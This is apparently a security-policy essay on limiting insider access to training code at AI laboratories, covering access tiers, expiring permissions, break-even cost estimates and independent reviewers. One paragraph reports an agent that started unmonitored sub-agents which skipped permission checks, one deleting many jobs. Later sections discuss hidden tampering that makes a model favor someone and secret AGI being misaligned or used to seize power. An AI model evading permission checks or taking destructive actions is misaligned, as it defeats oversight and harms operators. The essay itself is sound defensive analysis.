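Shared libraries can leak secrets in two ways. Tier 1 contains a mathematics library that all the laboratory's programs use. If a researcher adds a fast version of an unusual calculation to it, 1,200 people can guess that the next model needs that calculation. The researcher can keep the addition in tier 3 instead, but then someone has to maintain two versions of the library. The second leak is through code that the enclave takes from the library. Anyone with permission to change the library in tier 1 could use this to read tier 3 secrets, by adding code that copies a recipe and hides it in an innocent-looking log. To prevent this, the enclave should use a fixed version of each library and adopt a new one only after review.

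Configuration files can reveal a recipe even when the recipe itself is closed. The scheduling program that assigns jobs to chips belongs to tier 2, and researchers would naturally give it one file with everything about a run. The laboratory has to divide that file, so that the scheduler sees only this:

```
job: run7
chips: 8192
hours: 600
recipe: sealed/4f2a
```

A program in tier 3 uses the label on the last line to choose which settings to load. Ben can still multiply the first two numbers to learn that the run will take 4.9 million chip-hours.

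A few people have access to every tier, such as build server administrators, security investigators and some executives, which makes their accounts the most valuable to steal. The laboratory can give these people a separate account and laptop for each tier, and encrypt tier 3 so that an administrator can restart a server without being able to open its files. It can also remove most executives' access to code, because they don't need to read it.

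Monitoring programs create the same problem. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by insiders. In the four-tier laboratory, these records would contain material from every tier, so they would need an access list at least as strict as tier 3's.

Agents can also escape the rules that apply to the people who start them. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and weren't monitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion, and would have had no such sign if the agent had only read files. If a developer limits an agent to the rights of the person who started it, the same limit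 therefore has to cover any other agents that agent starts.

Outside suppliers may hold some tier 3 material before the laboratory does, for example if the laboratory buys reinforcement-learning environments from them. Suppliers' staff can also gain access they were not meant to have. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. The contractors did not get any weights.

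Papers, chat and documents are probably the hardest to control. A researcher may ask in a company-wide channel why the loss rose after she doubled the learning rate. A draft paper's appendix may list every setting that is restricted in the repository. Even security plans circulate widely. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to protect sensitive intellectual property, but gives the full version to all full-time employees.

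The laboratory therefore needs separate channels and document folders for tier 3, and its AI assistants must follow the same access restrictions. OpenAI engineers have described an internal agent that can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT*. The article also reports that OpenAI traces leaks by having a version of ChatGPT find the files or channels that contained the leaked information and list who had access to them. Such a search is far more useful when it lists 50 people than when it lists 1,200.

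## Just-in-time and expiring access

The laboratory in the previous section starts with 120 people who can read its most sensitive code. That number will grow unless someone removes readers as their work changes, and after a few years the tiers may barely restrict access. Just-in-time access deals with this by giving each permission an end date.

### How entitlements pile up

Suppose Chloe moves from training to billing. Her new manager requests access to `payments` on her first day, because she can't work without it. Nobody has as urgent a reason to remove her access to `recipes`, and her old team may want to keep asking her questions. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, use a change of department as their example of how people end up with too much access. They believe the problem is common, based on conversations with staff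 in finance, health care and other industries.

Chloe's old access then spreads to other people when managers copy it. When another engineer joins the billing team, the manager may ask for "the same access as Chloe" because neither of them knows exactly which permissions the job requires. The new engineer can read training recipes without ever having worked on training.

Nested groups make the growth in access harder to see. Say only one group, `pretraining`, can read the pretraining repository, and it has 50 members. During an outage, someone adds the group `cluster-oncall` to `pretraining`, and `cluster-oncall` contains another group, `cluster-staff`, with 210 members. The repository's access list still has one line, but 260 people can now read the recipes.

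An administrator who removes a permission that someone needed will hear about it the same day, but will probably never hear about an unneeded permission left in place, because it does no harm until someone misuses it. Fixing mistaken refusals also tends to widen access. Xu and colleagues (2017) found that when a system refused a legitimate user, system administrators often responded by granting too much access, in many cases through trial and error.

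Old permissions are especially useful to an intruder who takes over an account. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) describes a breach at Microsoft that began with an old test account. The account had accumulated enough privileges for the attacker to create malicious applications and extend the attack.

### How many permissions go unused

Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* reports that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their 3.6 billion permissions unused over 90 days. Oso sells permissions software, so it benefits from a high figure. The permissions were also for business applications, not source code.

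Academic researchers have measured something similar for programs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines only when something calls them. The applications needed 1,896 of the 538,390 permissions that developers had granted them, or about 0.35%. But the number granted includes every permission that a wildcard such as "all actions" covers, so a few careless lines can add thousands. Slightly under half of the applications had more permissions than they needed.

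An unused permission may still be needed. A Google engineer in 2015 would have opened well under 1% of the company's source files in any three months, yet most of Google's engineers depended on being able to search them all.

Nobody appears to have published how much read access to source code goes unused. A company that logs reads could measure this for itself by calculating, for each person, the share of the repositories they may read that they have not opened in the past 90 days.

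### A request, step by step

In the previous section's outage, Ben could not see the training recipe because only tier 3 staff may read it. With just-in-time access, he could ask for it:

1. Ben requests read access to the pretraining repository for four hours and gives a reason, incident 318. The form should steer him to the narrowest permission that would do. OpenAI's access system used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles, so that staff would depend less on broad ones.
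2. A program or a person approves the request. A program can check that the incident is open and that Ben is on call. Google offers its cloud customers automatic approval based on tickets like this, and also two levels of approval for riskier requests. For a recipe, the laboratory would probably want someone in tier 3 to agree.
3. The server adds an entry with an end time to the access list.
4. The server logs each file Ben opens and stores the log with his stated reason.
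5. At the end time, the entry stops working, even if everyone has forgotten about it.
6. If Ben needs longer, he asks again and explains why.

The entry might look like this:

```
who:       ben
may:       read
what:      pretraining repository
reason:    incident 318
approved:  tier 3 on-call engineer, 02:50
expires:   06:50
```

The same steps can give an AI agent access for a single task. *CreepScope* (2026) proposes ways to measure how much access agents keep after they finish using it.

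Someone who works on the recipes every day would gain nothing from asking for access each morning. Their access could last six months, or until they change teams. Just-in-time access therefore mainly helps with occasional readers and people who no longer need access. Like segmentation, it does little about the people closest to a secret.

### The average number of live grants

A rule from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average number of grants a person holds at once:

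live grants = new grants per year × average length in years

Suppose an engineer gains 24 access grants a year. If each grant lasts 30 days, the engineer holds an average of 24 × 30/365, or about two, at a time. If grants never expire, the engineer holds 24 after one year and 72 after three.

Renewals can undo much of this. If approvers renew half of all grants each time they expire, the average length doubles to 60 days and the engineer holds about four. If they renew nine out of ten, the average length is 300 days and the engineer holds about 20.

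We can use the same rule to compare expiring access with two older methods, periodic reviews and removal of access after a period without use. Suppose the engineer needs each grant for 30 days and uses it regularly throughout.

| Rule | Average length of a grant | Live grants |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | Until the engineer leaves | 72 after three years, and rising |
| Expiry after 12 months, no renewals | 12 months | 24 |
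| Yearly review that removes every unneeded grant | About 7 months | 14 |
| Removal after 45 days without use | 75 days | 5 |
| Expiry after 30 days, no renewals | 30 days | 2 |

The review works this well only if the reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss half of the unneeded grants each time, the engineer ends up with about 38. A manager reviewing a list of obscurely named permissions has little reason to remove any, since a wrong removal will bring a complaint. With expiry, access ends if the manager does nothing.

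Removing access after a period without use gives results close to those of expiry in the table, and it needs no requests or approvals. But a nightly program that downloads a repository under the engineer's account could keep a grant active indefinitely, as could a thief who regularly accesses the repository. The method also removes access that someone needs only once a year.

### What official guidance requires

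NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires organizations to tell account managers when someone transfers or no longer has a need-to-know, and to review accounts regularly. Each organization decides how soon to give that notice and how often to review accounts. NIST's statement on least privilege, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Least Privilege*, sets no time limit. Its rule for temporary and emergency accounts comes closer to just-in-time access. According to STIGViewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*, these accounts should end automatically after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator".

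The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, gives time limits for privileged access in *Restrict administrative privileges*. At the second of its three levels, privileged access to systems and applications ends after 12 months unless someone revalidates it, and after 45 days without use. Privileged access to data repositories has only the 12-month limit. Just-in-time administration is a general requirement only at the third level. These rules cover administrators' rights, so an AI developer would have to choose to apply them to engineers who read code.

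Neither document was written for AI laboratories. NIST plans to include a set of controls for AI developers in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which was still in development in October 2026.

### Deployments at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

According to Microsoft's *Zero Trust for source code access*, the company has since 2024 required engineers to log in again with a second factor, such as a fingerprint or a hardware key, before merging a change into a protected branch. The rule covers 61,000 repositories, and the company's shared protections cover over 100,000 engineers. Exceptions, such as those for automated changes, need an executive's approval and go into a register. Microsoft says the disruption is minimal but lists lost time and perceived inconvenience among the drawbacks, and it gives no measurements of either.

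Microsoft's check applies to changing code, not reading it, and the proof of identity expires rather than the permission. The check is good evidence that a company can check people at the moment they act, even at this scale. It is much weaker evidence that expiring read access would work, because engineers open files far more often than they merge changes.

Google's staff have no access to its cloud systems by default, and Google says that any access it grants is temporary and no broader than the role requires. For the services it runs, Google can also require a justification and a second person's approval. But it notes that removing engineers' access completely might not be viable, because they have to keep the services working.

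OpenAI's system is the closest to what an AI developer would need for training code. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research environments that hold algorithmic secrets as well as model weights. Access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it, and access to weights also needs more than one approver. OpenAI doesn't say how long access lasts or whether training code counts as sensitive.

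OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", so some had evidently remained until then. OpenAI says that raising its security standards caused great cost and delays to research, but most of the changes it describes concern isolating AI models, so expiring access could account for only a small part of both.

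### Copies that outlive the grant

When access expires, the copies an engineer has already made remain. If the engineer in the example clones a different repository under each grant, the laptop holds 72 repositories after three years, although the account can open only two. Expiry still stops the engineer from fetching later versions, and it limits what an intruder could fetch with the engineer's password. To limit the copies as well, the company has to keep the files on its own servers, as the laboratory does in tier 3.

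A dishonest insider can also ask for access. Levandowski looked up how to log in to Google's hardware server eight days before he copied files from it, so he may not have been using it regularly. Under an expiry rule, he might have had to request access and give a reason weeks before he resigned. But he led the lidar team, so an approver would probably have accepted almost any reason. The request would have been more useful afterwards, as a record for investigators to compare with the date of his resignation.

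### Approving by habit

If all 1,200 engineers at the laboratory made 24 requests a year, approvers would receive 28,800 a year. If one a year came from a thief, an approver who handled 200 a year would see a thief's request once in 144 years on average, and it would probably look like the others. After a few months of harmless requests, most people would start approving them without reading them.

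The laboratory can reduce this fatigue by letting a program approve low-risk requests, so that people review only unusual ones, such as a billing employee's first request for a data filter. It can also remove the need for some requests by providing automated tools. Google aims to have engineers change its production systems through such tools instead of accessing them directly. The checkpoint program that Ben ran during the outage is one such tool.

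### Delays and workarounds

Waiting for approval costs most when the work is urgent. If a training run sat idle for 20 minutes while someone tried to wake an approver, the delay would cost about $139,000 at the previous section's rate of $417,000 an hour.

People who can't get access in time often find another way. Sinclair and Smith heard of a refinery where the password to the control room was written on its door, because someone would have to get in if there was a fire. Another organization installed sensors that logged people out when they walked away, and staff covered the sensors with Styrofoam cups. At an AI developer, the likely equivalent is a colleague pasting a recipe into a chat. That is worse than a broad permission, because the access list and the read log don't cover the pasted copy. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, warns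 that the people who make security decisions often don't see such problems.

### Emergency access

Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, lets someone read code without waiting for approval and has the access reviewed afterward. For example, if no approver answers during an outage, an engineer can state a reason and get one hour of access. The system immediately alerts the repository's owners and records what the engineer opens, and someone who wasn't involved in the outage reviews the record the next working day.

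Hospitals have used such systems for years, and their experience is discouraging. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's patient records. Staff used the emergency route too often for it to count as an exception. Checking the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

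Engineers probably need emergency access less often than doctors do, since most of their work can wait until morning. The laboratory could therefore keep emergency uses rare enough for someone to read the record of each one. But a review comes too late to stop an insider who plans to leave the country the same night, so emergency access should go through tier 3's remote desktop like any other access.

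Rostad and Edsberg also found that the informative reasons helped show how staff could have gotten the information without the emergency route. If the laboratory's cluster engineers use the emergency route every week for the same kind of crash, the crash reports they receive probably leave out something they need.

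## Weighing slower work and weaker scrutiny against insider loss

The four-tier laboratory closes its training code to most of its staff and leaves its product code open. To judge whether that is a sensible place for the line, we can put figures into the first section's inequality, *p* × *L* × *r* > *C*. Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the lowest yearly chance of theft at which read limits pay for themselves:

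break-even *p* = *C* / (*L* × *r*)

*C* is the yearly cost of the limits, *L* is the loss from one serious theft, and *r* is the share of that loss the limits would prevent. Any figure below without a source is an assumption.

### Closing the whole codebase

Suppose each of the laboratory's 1,200 engineers costs $1 million a year, and strict need-to-know across all the code slows them down by 2%. The lost work costs $24 million a year. Maintaining access lists and handling requests costs another $4 million. Ten outages a year last longer because someone can't read a file, and each delay costs about $200,000, which adds $2 million. *C* is then $30 million.

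*L* can be set at the earlier estimate of $500 million for a method that halves the compute of a large training run. Other public estimates are of roughly the same size. Amodei, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, spoke in March 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical training recipe that would save hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. Neither source shows how its figure was reached.

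This estimate uses 30% for *r* because the people best placed to sell a secret usually work on it and would keep their access. The break-even chance of a serious theft is then $30 million / ($500 million × 0.3), or 20% a year, so closing everything is worth the cost only if the laboratory expects at least one such theft every five years.

### Closing only the most sensitive code

Now suppose the laboratory closes only tier 3, which holds the recipes, data filters and other model code. Having to use a remote desktop and separate repositories slows the 120 people who work there by 1%. The 210 cluster engineers who can no longer look up a recipe also slow by 1%, and the other 870 engineers by 0.1%. The lost work comes to about $4.2 million. Adding $2 million for administration and the same $2 million for outages brings *C* to $8.2 million.

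Most of the valuable secrets are in tier 3, so closing it might prevent 25% of the loss, nearly as much as closing everything.

| | Close everything | Close tier 3 only | Close the rest as well, once tier 3 is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $30 million | $8.2 million | $21.8 million |
| Share of the loss prevented | 30% | 25% | A further 5% |
| Loss prevented per theft | $150 million | $125 million | $25 million |
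| Break-even chance of theft | 20% | 6.5% | 87% |

If the true chance of theft is 10% a year, closing tier 3 saves more than it costs, but closing everything does not. If it is 40%, closing everything is better than closing nothing but worse than closing tier 3 alone. As the last column shows, the limits beyond tier 3 cost $21.8 million a year and would save only $25 million per theft, so the laboratory would need to expect almost one serious theft a year to justify them. A company that compares only full segmentation with full openness could therefore reasonably choose segmentation and still close far too much of its code.

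### The weakest figures

The result for tier 3 depends heavily on the assumptions. If *C* is between $4 million and $20 million, *L* between $100 million and $5 billion, and *r* between 10% and 50%, the break-even rate ranges from one theft in about 600 years (0.16% a year) to two thefts a year.

Most of that uncertainty comes from *L*, whose highest value is 50 times its lowest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to quantify the harm from particular thefts. The experts they consulted disagreed sharply about measures that would slow work. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense, which is hard to settle without an estimate of *L*. Most of the 20 experts were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better qualified to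 judge the threat than the lost productivity.

We know even less about *p*, and recent allegations involving OpenAI show how hard it is to decide what to count. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI accused a former employee of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitching the device to Apple. The same month, prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's AI technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*).

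Closing a code repository would not have stopped a hidden recorder. If a company includes such incidents in *p*, it has to lower *r*. Otherwise it will credit its read limits with preventing thefts that have nothing to do with code.

The estimate of *C* is the easiest of the four to improve, because a company can measure it on its own teams. Salaries may understate it, though. If an engineer's work is worth three times what the company pays for it, each hour of lost work is worth three times that hour's pay.

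### Measuring the loss in months of lead

A company racing its rivals may care more about time than money. A 2% slowdown loses it about seven days a year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described a fourfold yearly fall in cost. At that rate, a method that halves the cost of training is worth six months of progress.

With *r* at 30%, closing everything saves an average of 55 days of lead per theft, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of theft is above about 13%. Closing tier 3 alone loses 1.3 days a year and saves 46 days per theft, so it breaks even at a yearly chance of about 3%. Both break-even chances are lower than those calculated in dollars, but closing tier 3 alone is still much easier to justify than closing everything.

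This calculation assumes that a company's progress depends directly on how fast its engineers work. If chips are the main constraint, a small slowdown may hardly matter. The calculation also treats a day lost to slower work as equal to a day lost to theft. But a slowdown loses ground to every rival every year, while a theft helps only the thief and any buyers, and the stolen method soon becomes outdated. This difference favors leaving code open to insiders.

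### Losses that fall on other people

A company deciding how much to spend on limiting read access will naturally count its own losses but not the harm to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods could help people without expert knowledge develop dangerous capabilities. They single out techniques for improving a finished model, because a small team can apply them to a public model without paying for a full training run.

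A stolen method can also spread danger by making an existing capability cheaper to reproduce. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the number of actors with a reason to acquire a capability grows as the cost of reproducing it falls. The model is deliberately simplified, but it suggests that a theft could let many more groups obtain a dangerous capability sooner.

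National security also depends on how far ahead a country is in AI. IFP, a US think tank, recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage for managing the risks of automating AI research. A theft that shortened the lead by several months would reduce that time, and this loss would not appear in any company's accounts.

If these outside harms add $2 billion to the company's $500 million, the break-even chance for closing tier 3 falls from 6.5% to 1.3%. If the true chance is 3%, closing tier 3 loses the company money but leaves society as a whole better off. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly warns that market incentives undermine the security of valuable systems that companies use internally. Governments therefore have a reason to require such limits or help pay for them. The case for closing the whole codebase is weaker, because the break-even chance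 would still be 4%, and 17% for the part outside tier 3.

Some thefts harm the company more than the public. If a domestic competitor takes a method and uses it to sell a cheaper model, the victim loses money but customers gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society. Harm to the public is therefore likely to be largest when the stolen method has dangerous uses or the thief works for a hostile state.

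### Fewer people to notice a problem

Besides slowing work, read limits may leave fewer people able to notice when something is wrong. A safety researcher might report that a new model answers a set of honesty questions very well, unaware that the questions were in its training data. Someone who could read the code that prepared that data might have caught this.

Deliberate tampering is more serious. An insider could change a training recipe so that the model secretly favors one person's interests, and anyone who could read the recipe would have a chance of spotting the change. *AI Integrity* says protection against such hidden changes receives too little attention, while confidentiality receives at least some. Read limits improve confidentiality but can make tampering harder to detect.

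A rough calculation shows how much difference the number of readers could make. Suppose someone hides a change in the pretraining repository, which has 50 readers. Each of them has a 1% chance of noticing it within a year. If the repository were open, each of the laboratory's other 1,150 engineers would have a 0.1% chance. Assuming people notice things independently, the chance that at least one person does is:

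- open repository: 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> × 0.999<sup>1,150</sup> = 81%
- closed repository: 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 39%

The outsiders matter only because there are so many of them. The 0.1% figure may be too high, since most billing engineers would never open a training recipe. If each outsider's chance were 0.01%, opening the repository would raise the total only to 46%. The objection is therefore strongest for people who have a reason to look, such as safety researchers and engineers on neighboring teams.

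### Secrecy and power inside a laboratory

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) argues more broadly against secrecy. It predicts that a company which builds AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, will keep it secret for months in an internal silo. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. The essay predicts that such a group would approve a system that does not really have the goals its developers intended. Even if the system had those goals, the people who controlled it could use it to seize power.

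The essay compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. If AI laboratories repeated that pattern, their compartments would keep out overseers more reliably than spies, so *r* would be low and the loss of scrutiny high. But a single project from the 1940s is weak evidence about what a modern company's access controls can do.

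The essay also argues mainly for public knowledge of what the newest models can do, rather than against closed code repositories. It calls on companies to publish a "safety case", their argument for why a model is not dangerous, and suggests letting at least 10,000 outside researchers use the models a company runs internally. It does not ask companies to publish their training code, and it accepts that the weights should be kept from terrorists. A laboratory could follow all of its recommendations and still let only 50 people read its pretraining recipes. The essay acknowledges that openness would tell some bad actors things sooner, but concludes that openness is still worthwhile.

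*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, raises a similar concern about power building up undetected. It recommends an oversight board that shares information with selected outsiders, and channels for whistleblowers to report what the board misses.

Compartments can discourage whistleblowers. An employee who hears a rumor about another team can't check it. An employee on that team can, but is easier to identify after reporting a danger, because the same short list of readers that helps a company trace a thief also helps it trace a whistleblower.

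*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. OpenAI was already using tents by then, so some compartmentalization evidently doesn't prevent staff from raising an alarm. But people can form such fears by using a model or hearing about its tests, so the report does not show whether access to code played a part.

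### Reviewers who can read every compartment

The laboratory can recover much of the lost scrutiny by appointing a few named reviewers who may read all of tier 3. In the example of the hidden change, suppose it appoints five full-time reviewers of training code, each with a 20% chance of noticing the change. Together with the 50 regular readers, they raise the chance of detection to 80%, almost the same as in the open repository.

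The reviewers cost $5 million a year, which raises the break-even chance for closing tier 3 from 6.5% to about 10.5% on the company's own accounts. They seem more worthwhile if the accounts include harm to everyone. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone hides a dangerous change, and the change does $2.5 billion of harm when nobody notices it, closing the repository without reviewers adds about $10 million a year in expected harm. That is more than the $8.2 million a year that the limits cost. The reviewers would remove nearly all of the added harm for $5 million a year.

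These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, but five people with the same manager may all be reluctant to report the same thing. Someone outside the project should therefore appoint the reviewers, and the project's leader should not be able to dismiss them or remove their access. The reviewers need read-only access. Every employee should know their names, so that an engineer who suspects a problem in a closed repository can ask one of them to look.

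Reviewers also have to see the original files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate formal compartments with a scenario in which a researcher who needs to know about another team's training recipe receives a summary that omits the sensitive techniques. That is a sensible way to help a colleague do her job, but a summary would be useless for finding misconduct, because the people under review would decide what it included.

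Several measures in the same framework would help with scrutiny. The second of its five levels includes whistleblower protection. The fourth adds independent security assessments of each compartment, and mandatory vacations and job rotation, which can expose irregularities while the usual person is away.

The fifth level, meant to stop the most capable states, conflicts with cross-compartment review because it bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from accessing any other. In the scenario for this level, the researcher doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Each compartment could have its own reviewer, but nobody would see how the parts fit together. A data filter and a reward program might each look harmless but produce a dangerous model together. A laboratory that adopted this level would have to exempt a few reviewers.

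### Outside auditors

Reviewers employed by the company can't do much if its leaders are the problem. Outsiders are more independent, but they currently see very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that policymakers and the public know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally, though it acknowledges that companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets.

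Much of the information an auditor needs is outside the source code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists internal uses of AI, evaluation results and incident reports. An auditor could detect many dangerous uses of a model from these without opening a training recipe. To look for a hidden change in the recipe, the auditor would have to read the code, and could do so at the laboratory through tier 3's remote desktop, without taking a copy away.

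*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish short summaries of how they govern their internal systems. They would give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels, as auditors in other industries already do. These details would include which employees can access internal models, so an outsider could check whether the list had become suspiciously short.

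The paper also suggests that auditors agree to keep their reviews confidential, because companies will be more open if a bad result won't embarrass them. This makes sense for ordinary weaknesses, but if an auditor finds that executives are misusing a model, a promise to report only to the company would let those executives decide what to do about it. The contract should therefore specify which findings the auditor must take to a regulator, and how soon.
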